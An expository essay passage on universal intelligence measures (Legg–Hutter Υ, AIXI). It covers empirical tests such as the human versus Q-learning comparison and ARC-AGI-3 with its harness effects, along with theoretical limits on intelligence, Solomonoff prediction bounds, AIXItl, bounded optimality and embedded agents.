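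In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version without the adaptive part. Each environment is a small network of cells in which two characters, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed pattern of moves. Good leaves positive rewards behind and Evil leaves negative ones. The examinee moves between the cells and has to work out which character is which. A test has seven exercises, growing from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps, and takes a person about 20 minutes.

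Twenty doctoral students and staff from a university department each took a different test. A Q-learning program took the same twenty tests, so the people as a group and the program each did 140 exercises.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, from −1 to 1 | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The difference in means between people and Q-learning is not statistically significant (P = 0.506). The reported statistics imply a 95% interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09. A larger experiment would narrow this range but would be unlikely to show a large human advantage on this test.

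Insa-Cabrera and colleagues treat the result as evidence against the test, because they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. People learn languages and professions, while this program fills in a table of numbers. A test of general ability that gives both about the same score probably doesn't measure what separates them. It could still be used to compare people with each other, or programs with each other, but it fails as a common scale for both.

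Preparation may be part of the explanation. The experimenters had chosen the program's settings by testing 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each on environments of this kind, whereas the people came without practice. However, the people could carry experience from one exercise to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues put more blame on the choice of environments. Simple patterns dominate, and because Good and Evil never react to the examinee, even complex environments allow no rich interaction. They would give more weight to environments that reward social ability and knowledge built up step by step. Legg and Veness add that algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns. They also object that the environments don't come from a universal machine, which makes the experiment weak evidence about Υ itself.

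It still raises an awkward question for Υ, which also favours short programs. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If so, they would have to say either that people are less generally intelligent than we think or that Υ measures something other than general intelligence.

### Sampling games

Schaul and colleagues propose getting richer environments by drawing games at random from a game description language, in which every valid text defines a playable game. The probability of a game falls with its complexity, which they measure as Levin's Kt does, by length and running time. If the game has a built-in opponent, such as a chess program, the opponent's code and running time also count, so games against stronger opponents tend to have lower probability.

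The description language takes over the role of the reference machine. Noughts and crosses takes two pages to describe in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition but six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. Since weights fall exponentially with description length, changing the language could make the game vastly more or less likely to appear. Unlike BF, none of the existing game description languages can express every computable game.

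Many random games would be trivial or impossible to win. Schaul and colleagues reply that all competent agents would do equally well in these, so the ranking would depend on the interesting games. That is right, but if only one game in ten separates two agents, the tester needs ten times as many games to tell them apart, even when both agents play the same ones. The proposal is a sketch and includes no scores.

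### Unfamiliar games for language models

Success at known games can be a poor predictor of success at new ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse and Blüml, 2025) describes trained game-playing agents that fail when a game gets easier, for example when the cars are removed from a road they have to cross. Language models' scores can also be misleading, because their training data may include the test.

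*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that, on the foundation's earlier puzzle tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour names in its reasoning, although its instructions contained only numbers and never mentioned the test. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen such puzzles in training.

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of games that the foundation's studio designed to be unlike existing ones. The agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas introduced in earlier ones. To check that two games differed enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

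The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for official tests, and 55 private ones for a competition. According to *Schema* (2026), the score compares how many actions the agent and first-time human players take on each level. The penalty for exceeding the human number is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. If a game has six levels weighted 1 to 6, an agent that matches people on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 1)/21, or 33%.

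People could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%.

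These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one passes on only the notes the model saves. The other, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
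|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Others had found the same effect earlier in the year. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6's score. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%.

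In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the score to the harness. Under Υ, however, GPT-6 Astra is a different agent with each harness. The distinction between model and harness matters for estimating what the model could do, and the score with the standard harness was a serious underestimate of that.

Limits on hardware and time also lower scores. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, programs run offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open-source model, one graphics processor and nine hours. The entry tests hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions and saves the confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files.

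Scores may also depend on how the model receives the grid. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores, although the foundation wanted to test reasoning rather than perception.

ARC-AGI-3 resembles Υ in that the agent has to discover its task by acting, wasting fewer actions earns a higher score, and computation between actions doesn't affect the score. But its environments come from a design team instead of a universal machine, and they require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The score doesn't depend on program length, and harder levels within a game count for more. Scores are also scaled to a human baseline, so the benchmark can't rank systems that all reach 100%. It is better evidence than AIQ of how a system handles problems that people find natural, but much weaker evidence of its average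 performance over all computable environments.

*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, departs from Υ in the opposite direction. It tests frontier models using algorithmic information theory and avoids human-centred questions, but it scores compression and prediction rather than action. Like the C-test, it therefore leaves out exploration.

If we treat the 55 semi-private games as a random sample of what the studio might produce, the sampling error of a 62.7% score is at most about 13 points either way. A few hundred more games would cut that to about 5 points, but would not close the 36-point gap between the two harnesses at maximum effort, because both scores come from the same games.

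## Whether the maximum score limits future systems

A system that scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark's maximum, may still have room to improve. Some of the researchers behind Υ have taken its maximum to suggest a limit on intelligence itself. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) observes that if AIXI is the most intelligent agent, intelligence has an upper limit. At face value, this would rule out an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise far beyond the human level. *From AGI to ASI*, which Tim Genewein wrote with Legg, Hutter and others, calls AIXI the theoretical limit of superintelligence and uses it as an upper bound on future systems.

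### The argument and its premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The world is a computable environment.
2. Any future AI system is an agent in this framework.
3. The same reference machine sets the weights for AIXI's planning and for everyone's score.
4. AIXI has the highest possible score on that machine.

It follows that no future system can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI.

The last three premises are enough for this conclusion, which holds even for incomputable agents. The first premise connects the score to the real world. Υ counts only computable environments, so an incomputable world would have no weight, and a system's performance in it would not affect its score. Hutter assumes that Turing machines can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind, though he thinks his discussion seldom depends on this. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence against the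 assumption. *From AGI to ASI* calls it widely accepted, but mentions Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. Even if the assumption is true, it only guarantees that our world has some weight, which may be extremely small.

The second premise is easy to accept as a description, because anything with inputs and outputs has a policy, including a collective of millions of copies, which *From AGI to ASI* allows to count as one system. But the framework puts the agent outside its environment. A real computer is part of the world, where it uses electricity and where somebody can read or change its program. Two systems with the same policy always have the same Υ, but in reality the one that costs more to run may be switched off sooner. AIXI also can't be part of any environment in the class, because AIXI is incomputable and the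 class contains only computable environments.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews several attempts to repair this. In reflective AIXI, which came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. The paper calls this an excellent approach, but reflective AIXI's model of intelligence still assumes unlimited computation. Another theory, space-time embedded intelligence, seems to cover every problem of embeddedness, but the paper questions its usefulness because it assumes so little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes AIXI as a gold standard for single agents and develops a framework for several agents that learn together. However, the maximum of Υ comes from the original framework, so it limits a system's policy but nothing else about the machine that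 carries out the policy.

Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI that plans with a different reference machine can score close to the minimum, so the third premise matters. The fourth holds by definition if later rewards are discounted. Without discounting there may be no best policy, but the scores still have a least upper bound. The argument is therefore sound, but its importance depends on what a limit on Υ prevents a system from doing.

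### What the limit implies for a single task

Υ is a weighted average, so a limit on it still allows very high values in individual environments. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576. A specialist could earn the full reward there while AIXI earned nothing, and that failure would lower AIXI's score by less than one millionth.

For example, suppose a lock allows only one attempt, and that 8 bits of the environment's program describe the lock and 12 bits give its code. There are then 4,096 such environments, one for each code. AIXI gets no clue about the code, so its attempt can open at most one of these locks. A system whose designers know the actual lock's code will open it. That system would fail with the other 4,095 codes, so it has no advantage over AIXI across all the locks together, but it has the largest possible advantage on the actual lock.

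The general limit on a single task follows from the definition of Υ. No environment contributes a negative amount, so an agent's score is at least as large as the contribution of any one environment μ:

Υ(π) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Multiplying both sides by 2^(K(μ)) gives

V(π, μ) ≤ 2^(K(μ)) × Υ(π)

For an agent with a score of 0.3 and an environment with a 20-bit program, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 315,000. Since a value can never exceed 1, the inequality gives no information in this case. It restricts this agent's value only in environments with a one-bit program.

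The inequality is hardly more useful for agents with low scores. The class includes an environment that gives the full reward in the first cycle whatever the agent does. If the shortest program for this environment has *h* bits, every agent scores at least 2^(−h), and the right-hand side is at least 1 for every environment of complexity *h* or more. Υ can therefore restrict an agent's value only in environments simpler than this trivial one.

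Comparing an agent with AIXI gives a somewhat better limit. AIXI has the highest total, so an agent that outperforms it in some environments must lose at least as much in others, after weighting. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter states that, for prediction, a loss in one environment allows a gain in another of at most that loss times the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. The same reasoning applies to agents. An environment of 10 bits weighs 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits, so an agent that gives up a thousandth of the reward in the first could go from no reward to the full reward in the second. Hutter adds that most environments are completely random and uninteresting, so small losses in all of them could allow excellent performance in the few interesting ones.

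The limit is stricter for groups of environments that have most of the weight. Let *s* be a group's share of the total weight. A rival's average can be at most 1 below AIXI's outside the group, so it can be at most (1 − s)/s above AIXI's inside the group.

| Group's share of the weight | Largest possible lead over AIXI's average |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 1 (no restriction) |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.01 |
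| 99.9% | 0.001 |

*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on particular benchmarks, but says AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set of tasks becomes broader. How broad the set must be depends on the gap between their scores. If AIXI's Υ is 0.001 higher than its rival's, AIXI is certain to win on the set only once the environments left out weigh less than 0.001 in total. Adding thousands of tests in programming, medicine and law might not be enough, because their combined weight can be tiny. The guarantee also assumes that the tests weight tasks by program length, which ordinary benchmarks don't do.

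### How close computable agents can come

No program can compute AIXI's actions, so no real system can have exactly the maximum score. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to it, because a program can memorise a finite number of AIXI's actions.

The proof assumes that later rewards are discounted. With a geometric discount γ, the rewards after cycle *k* make up at most this share of the total value:

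(γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + …) / (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = γ^k

The memorising agent then takes four steps to construct:

1. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable difference from AIXI's score.
2. Choose *k* large enough that γ^k is less than ε.
3. Write down AIXI's action for every history that could occur in the first *k* cycles.
4. Make an agent that looks up its actions in this table for *k* cycles and repeats one fixed action from then on.

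The table is finite, so a program can contain it. In every environment, the agent has the same expected rewards as AIXI for the first *k* cycles, and all later rewards together can make a difference of less than ε. Its average score over all environments is therefore within ε of AIXI's.

With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, *k* must be 459, because 0.99^458 is just above 0.01 and 0.99^459 is just below it. Suppose each percept is a single bit. The table needs one entry for the first action, two for the second, four for the third and so on, which adds up to

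1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^458 = 2^459 − 1, or about 10^138 entries

It doesn't need separate entries for different past actions, because AIXI's percepts so far determine those actions. The next table shows how the numbers depend on the discount, with the tolerance still at 0.01.

| Discount γ | Cycles to memorise | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 127 |
| 0.9 | 44 | about 2 × 10^13 |
| 0.99 | 459 | about 10^138 |
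| 0.999 | 4,603 | about 4 × 10^1,385 |

At γ = 0.99 the table already has far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Filling it in is another obstacle, because the proof shows that the right table exists but doesn't give a way to find its entries. No general method can calculate even the 127 entries in the first row, which are AIXI's actions.

A similar result holds for Legg and Hutter's version without discounting. An agent's expected rewards in the universal mixture add up to at most 1, so for any chosen tolerance there is a cycle after which the remaining expected rewards add up to less than that tolerance. A program that memorises the agent's actions up to that cycle therefore scores lower by no more than the tolerance, although no simple formula gives the number of cycles.

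The maximum is therefore the lowest correct limit, even for computable agents. But the proof also shows that an agent can get a nearly perfect score while being useless for almost all of its existence. From cycle 460 onwards, the agent in the example repeats one action and ignores everything it observes, yet its score is within 0.01 of AIXI's because the discount gives the later cycles so little weight.

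### Comparing AIXI with a trained model

AIXI starts without any data, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone uses it. If an environment consisted only of ten translations from French, a trained model would do well and AIXI would fail, because it would have had no French to learn from. The limit still holds, because a program for this environment has to contain a good deal of French, which makes the program long and gives the environment very little weight.

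*From AGI to ASI* points out that AIXI is a learning algorithm and shouldn't be compared directly with a trained model. One fair comparison is between AIXI and the combination of a model's architecture and training algorithm, where AIXI and the combination both start from nothing and collect reward over their whole lifetime. The other is between a trained model and an AIXI that has received the same training data.

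Giving AIXI the training data can make the limit much stricter for an individual task. Suppose the environment μ starts with a weight of 2^(−20) and gives the data a probability of 2^(−5), for a product of 2^(−25). If the products for all other environments add up to 2^(−30), Bayes' rule makes μ 32 times as likely as all the others combined, so its share of the weight is about 97%. AIXI then maximises the average under these new weights. The formula for groups implies that no agent continuing from the same point can beat AIXI's value in μ by more than 1/32, or about 0.03, compared with a possible lead of 1 before the data arrived.

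This works only if the data show which task the agent faces. A million pages about locks would not help AIXI in the earlier example unless they contained a clue to the code. *From AGI to ASI* also notes that observing others is not always enough to learn how to act. If doctors gave a drug to the sickest patients, medical records might show that patients who took it died more often, even though the drug was not the reason.

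It is also hard to say what "the same data" includes. Engineers choose an architecture, adjust its settings and select its training material, and these choices contain information about the tasks they have in mind. The Q-learning program, for example, was tuned before it was compared with people. A model could beat an AIXI that received the same training text but not the information in the engineers' choices.

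The maximum score implies at most that a trained model can't do better, on average, than an AIXI with all the information that went into making the model. This limit rises as information accumulates. A system built in ten years may have experimental results that nobody has today, but the AIXI to compare it with would have them too. Hutter similarly says that agents at the upper limit of intelligence could still differ in speed and available information, and much of the uncertainty about future systems concerns these two differences.

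### Solomonoff's error bound

*From AGI to ASI* says that the theory of AIXI gives a precise limit on data efficiency, which is how well a system can do with a given amount of data. The claim rests on Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI uses to learn about its environment. Solomonoff's bound limits the total squared error of his own predictor, but other predictors can do better. For example, a predictor that knows the true distribution μ from the beginning has a total squared error of 0.

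A later theorem does compare his predictor with others. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, counts wrong guesses about the next bit of a sequence. Solomonoff's predictor guesses whichever bit it considers more likely, and the rival can use any method, even an incomputable one. If the rival is expected to make E errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make fewer than

E + H + √(4EH + H²)

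where H is at most about 0.69 × K(μ), plus a constant. The table leaves out the constant and takes a rule μ of 100 bits, so that H is about 69.

| Rival's errors | Limit for Solomonoff's predictor | Excess over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 139 |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,016,721 | 1.7% |

The theorem also limits how much better a rival can be than Solomonoff's predictor. Over a long and noisy sequence, no rival can have a much lower error rate. But on a perfectly predictable sequence, a rival might make no errors while Solomonoff's predictor makes up to 139. This difference could be decisive for a system that has to act after seeing only a few examples.

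*The New AI* goes further in describing Hutter's later bounds, stating that in general "no other predictor can do better than that". This is roughly right for guarantees that cover a whole class of sequences. Hutter gives the simple example of all sequences of *n* bits. For any predictor with fixed rules, one of these sequences has the opposite of the predicted bit at every step, so no such predictor can guarantee fewer than *n* errors on every sequence. But the statement is false for individual sequences, because for each one some predictor makes no errors.

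Chance in an individual task limits how well any predictor can do on it. In another of Hutter's examples, a dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. A fixed rule determines which die the dealer throws. A player pays $3 a round to guess the colour and receives $5 for a correct guess. Someone who knows the rule bets on the likelier colour, is wrong a third of the time and gains an average of 2/3 × $5 − $3, or about $0.33 a round. No system, however intelligent, can be wrong less often without more information about the throws.

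Solomonoff's predictor has to learn the rule first. Hutter's bound guarantees it a profit after about 229 rounds for each bit of the rule's complexity, again ignoring a constant, or about 2,290 rounds for a 10-bit rule. A system that already had records of the dealer's earlier games could be in profit much sooner. The limit of one error in three comes from the colours of the dice, and anyone can calculate it without Solomonoff's theory.

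### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the human score

Hutter uses two games, which also have limits of this kind, to explain how intelligence could have a maximum. He first imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe. Programs can easily learn a perfect strategy there by playing against themselves. After that, a faster computer can't make them play any better, so speed could explode in this world without an explosion in intelligence.

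Chess also has a perfect strategy, the exhaustive search described earlier, but it takes so much computation that real programs can only approach perfect play. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player. He expects that real systems could likewise approach AIXI's score but never reach it.

The games are more convincing than the general argument because each of these worlds contains a single task. The best possible result against a perfect tic-tac-toe player is a draw, and no future system can do better. We can't derive such a limit for any particular task from the maximum of Υ. The chess example also shows that we can be certain of a limit and still learn little from it about future progress. We know that perfect play exists, but not how far the best programs are from it or how many more games a better program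 would win.

Even in chess, the limit depends on the opponent. The perfect strategy is designed for an opponent who always finds the best reply, so it may only draw against someone who would have fallen into a trap. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the opponent is part of the environment. A game against a careless player is therefore a different task from a game against a perfect one, and it has a higher maximum score.

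Hutter then asks where humans stand on the scale. If they are far below the maximum, machines could advance so far that people would in effect witness an intelligence explosion. If they are already close to it, machines with enormous computing power but similar senses and means of acting would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible to them. He notes that behaviour once considered irrational often turns out to be rational when the right goal is identified, so people may already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals. He doubts this but can't rule it out, and he sees no good reason why humans should be near the top of a scale that places worms below dogs and dogs below humans.

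The answer probably would not settle how much machines could surpass us. Suppose people scored 0.60 and AIXI 0.61. The gap of 0.01 equals the combined weight of about 10,500 environments with 20-bit programs, or about 11 billion with 40-bit programs. A machine that scored between the two could therefore be perfect at an enormous number of tasks at which people fail completely. Hutter accepts that a tiny difference in Υ might determine which of two advanced agents survives or gains power. A wide gap might matter much less. An environment with a 2-bit program has a weight of 1/4, so people could lose 0.2 by doing badly in one trivial game.

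### Predictions about particular abilities

*From AGI to ASI* uses the Legg–Hutter score, Υ, to show that intelligence is a continuum. It doesn't apply the score literally or use it to make numerical predictions. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a guide, the paper gives the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the end point of the same scale. Because intelligence is a continuum, the paper treats exact thresholds for AGI and ASI as unnecessary.

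A continuum is a reasonable assumption, but the paper also relies on a significant difference in Υ between AGI and ASI, which the definitions don't guarantee. If the two differ in their success at complex tasks that people care about, the difference in Υ could be negligible, because even a million such tasks may have almost no weight in it. A superintelligent system would probably also be better at simple, unfamiliar problems, which could raise its score much more, but this requires a separate assumption that systems better at the complex tasks are also better at the simple ones.

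The paper compares the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for building a modern engine. The comparison is fair on that point, but thermodynamics also sets a limit for each engine. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work. The maximum of Υ gives no such limit for translation, surgery or any other particular task.

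The paper lists other limits that apply to any superintelligence, including those from physics, computational complexity and logic. It similarly concedes that these don't easily show whether a concrete ability is possible. Its examples are curing ageing, simulating a full human brain and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

AIXI's score doesn't show whether a future system could cure ageing. Suppose an environment gives a reward only if the agent finds a cure. If some sequence of experiments and treatments would work, some policy carries it out, whether or not AIXI would choose the same actions. If human biology allows no cure, every agent earns nothing. AIXI's score, the maximum of Υ, is the same in both cases, because it is a sum over all computable environments and doesn't depend on which of them is the real world.

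## Limits for agents with finite resources

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score only because the definition lets it compute without limit. A real system must produce each action with a finite program, on a particular machine, before the action stops being useful. Under those conditions there are several different maximums, most of which depend on the machine.

### Speed and intelligence

In his paper on whether intelligence can explode, Hutter asks whether the faster of two algorithms is more intelligent if both always give the same outputs. Υ gives both the same score because they have the same policy. Hutter then imagines a virtual world that runs entirely on one computer. If the computer becomes a thousand times faster, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which then seems to slow down. Speeding up one inhabitant alone gives it more time to think about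 each observation. Speeding up only its surroundings gives it more information for each decision, but less time to think. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

Υ can ignore an agent's speed because the next cycle begins only after the agent has acted. In traffic, other cars keep moving while a driving program calculates. Suppose each cycle lasts a tenth of a second, and the program outputs "no action" until it has finished calculating. On one computer it brakes after ten seconds, in cycle 100. On a computer 50 times faster, it brakes in cycle 2. These are different policies, so they can have different Υ scores.

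Faster hardware also helps only if the program uses it well. Hutter notes that on complex learning problems, many algorithms level off below the best possible performance, even with unlimited computing power.

### Why strong predictors must be complex

A program's finite length limits what it can learn, even with unlimited time. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must have roughly that complexity itself.

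A predictor here is a program that reads the start of a sequence of bits and guesses the next one. It can take as long as it needs, but it must always answer. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors. The proof has four steps:

1. For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence of opposites, like the one in Hutter's earlier example, in which *p* guesses every bit wrong.
2. A program can generate this sequence by running *p* and reversing each guess. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a constant that covers the extra instructions.
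3. Suppose *p* learns every sequence with a complexity of at most *n*. It doesn't learn the sequence of opposites, so the complexity of that sequence must be above *n*.
4. It follows that K(*p*) is greater than *n* − *c*.

If the extra instructions take 50 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence up to 10,000 bits must have a complexity above 9,950 bits. Guessing at random doesn't avoid the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

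The theorem allows a simple predictor to learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a trillion random bits and continues with zeros forever. But there is no best computable predictor. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what it guesses. A slightly longer program can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, and otherwise copy the original predictor. The new program learns this sequence as well as every sequence the original learns. Legg extends his results to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward.

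Legg also proved that beyond some level of complexity, it is impossible to prove that any particular predictor is this powerful. Suppose a proof existed that some predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. A program could then search through all proofs, stop at the first such proof and print the predictor. The search program needs the axioms, the rules of proof and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits in total. The predictor would then have a complexity of at most 10,000 bits, but the theorem requires about a million. So no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, the problem begins at around 1,000 bits. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

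These results matter less for sequences that occur in nature. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program eventually needs fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce the *n*th bit. At the 400th bit, that limit is about 10¹²⁰ steps, roughly the number of operations that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated the whole universe may have performed. Any program that produces a sequence requiring a complex predictor must reach or exceed the limit again and again, so it is hard to see how a physical process could produce much of such a sequence.

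The short predictor is too slow to use, however. After 100 bits, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg points out that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so generating a sequence that defeats a predictor takes little longer than running the predictor.

### AIXItl

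To handle finite resources, Hutter proposes AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only agent programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle. He first considers a simpler design, which averages over short, fast models of the environment and plans by brute force. He rejects it because it is only guaranteed to do as well as other brute-force planners, and a brute-force chess program given a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

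AIXItl compares whole agents instead:

1. It checks every string of a chosen length, to see whether the string proves that some agent program never overestimates its own future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
2. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs for up to *t* steps. Each program suggests an action and estimates the reward it expects to earn.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

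Without the proofs, a bad program could win simply by giving an inflated estimate.

According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, each cycle takes time proportional to 2^*l* × *t*. The search for proofs of length *P* takes time proportional to *P*² × 2^*P*, but happens only once. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and *t* is a million steps, a cycle takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years to choose one action.

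AIXItl reaches the highest reward estimate that any program within the limits can back with a proof, which can be well below what the best program would earn. Hutter lets a program report an estimate of 0 when it can't guarantee more, so AIXItl may pass over an excellent program whose quality nobody can prove. AIXItl also uses about 2^*l* times as much computation as the programs it competes with, so it isn't the best agent for the computer it runs on.

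### The best program for a given machine

Five years before Hutter introduced AIXI, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had proposed judging an agent by what its own computer allows. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object to the usual ideal of an agent that always takes the best action, because finding that action takes time. A chess program may be certain to find the best move eventually and still need 10⁵⁰ times too long. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine has a higher expected performance:

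best program = the program *q*, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest Σ p(E) × V(q, M, E), summed over environments E

Here p(E) is the probability of an environment and V is how well the program does in that environment on that machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 possible programs. Because this number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected result at chess under tournament rules against a given group of grandmasters. It won't play perfectly, but a program that searched for perfect moves would run out of time and lose.

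Russell and Subramanian find bounded-optimal programs for some simple machines, such as a mail sorter that has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. One of their numerical examples has three procedures and a deadline that is equally likely to come at any moment in a ten-second period. An answer has no value after the deadline. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a machine twice as fast.

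| Procedure | Value of its answer | Running time | Expected value | Expected value at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

On either machine, running several procedures in a row does no better than running the best single one. Doubling the speed therefore raises the maximum from 0.25 to 0.455 and changes which procedure is best. A maximum for today's computers doesn't apply to the next generation. The maximum also isn't easy to find, since Russell and Subramanian don't know the best chess program for their 8-megabyte computer.

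Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, combine bounded optimality with Υ. They keep a universal weighting over computable environments but consider only agents with fixed memory and a fixed number of steps per cycle. These agents may rewrite their own programs. The best of them is a program that the machine can run, whereas AIXI, they note, would compute forever without taking an action. However, no program can compute which of these bounded agents is best.

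### Software and the hardware that runs it

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that claims about the intelligence of software alone are subjective. A program *f*₁ affects the world *f*₃ only through the hardware *f*₂ that interprets it, so the outcome is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)). The same bits might play chess on one processor and crash on another. Bennett calls ignoring the hardware's role "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. His main example is Leike and Hutter's result that AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine.

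He is right that a program has no behaviour until something runs it, but Υ scores a policy, which already includes the effect of the hardware. The dependence Leike and Hutter found comes from the weights given to the environments, so it would remain even if every agent ran on identical hardware.

Bennett treats the mind as part of the environment and describes a physical system by its "vocabulary", the set of basic statements it can express. Among the policies that fit the known examples, he prefers the "weakest" (the one compatible with the most possibilities) to the one with the shortest description. He argues that the weakest policy is the most likely to work on new cases if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. The upper bound he proposes is the weakest correct policy in the best possible vocabulary.

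Bennett defends treating tasks as equally likely by arguing that nothing in the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weights are still a choice, and people who weight tasks differently could reach a different bound. Bennett concedes that no real system can reach his bound, because real vocabularies are finite. He also suggests that artificial general intelligence will be safer and more limited than theorists have supposed. The bound gives little support for this because it includes no comparison with human ability, so a system could fall far short of it and still greatly surpass people.

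### Agents that their environment computes

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts AIXI, which has to be larger than its environment, with embedded agents, which are part of their environment, smaller than it and made of similar components. Orseau and Ring define maximum intelligence for embedded agents.

In the first of two stages, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code and memory, although a separate computer still runs the agent. An environment could then detect one particular agent's code and always give that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

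In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent, and its own rules determine how much computing the agent gets. Actions and observations disappear from the formula, which uses only the successive states of the agent:

V(history) = Σ ρ(next state | history) × [γ × u(history, next state) + V(history, next state)]

The probabilities ρ describe how the environment changes the agent, *u* is a utility function, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The best agent is the starting program of at most *l* bits with the highest V. Orseau and Ring suggest that in our world *l* is the number of bits programmers are prepared to use for the first version. The agent can grow beyond that length afterwards.

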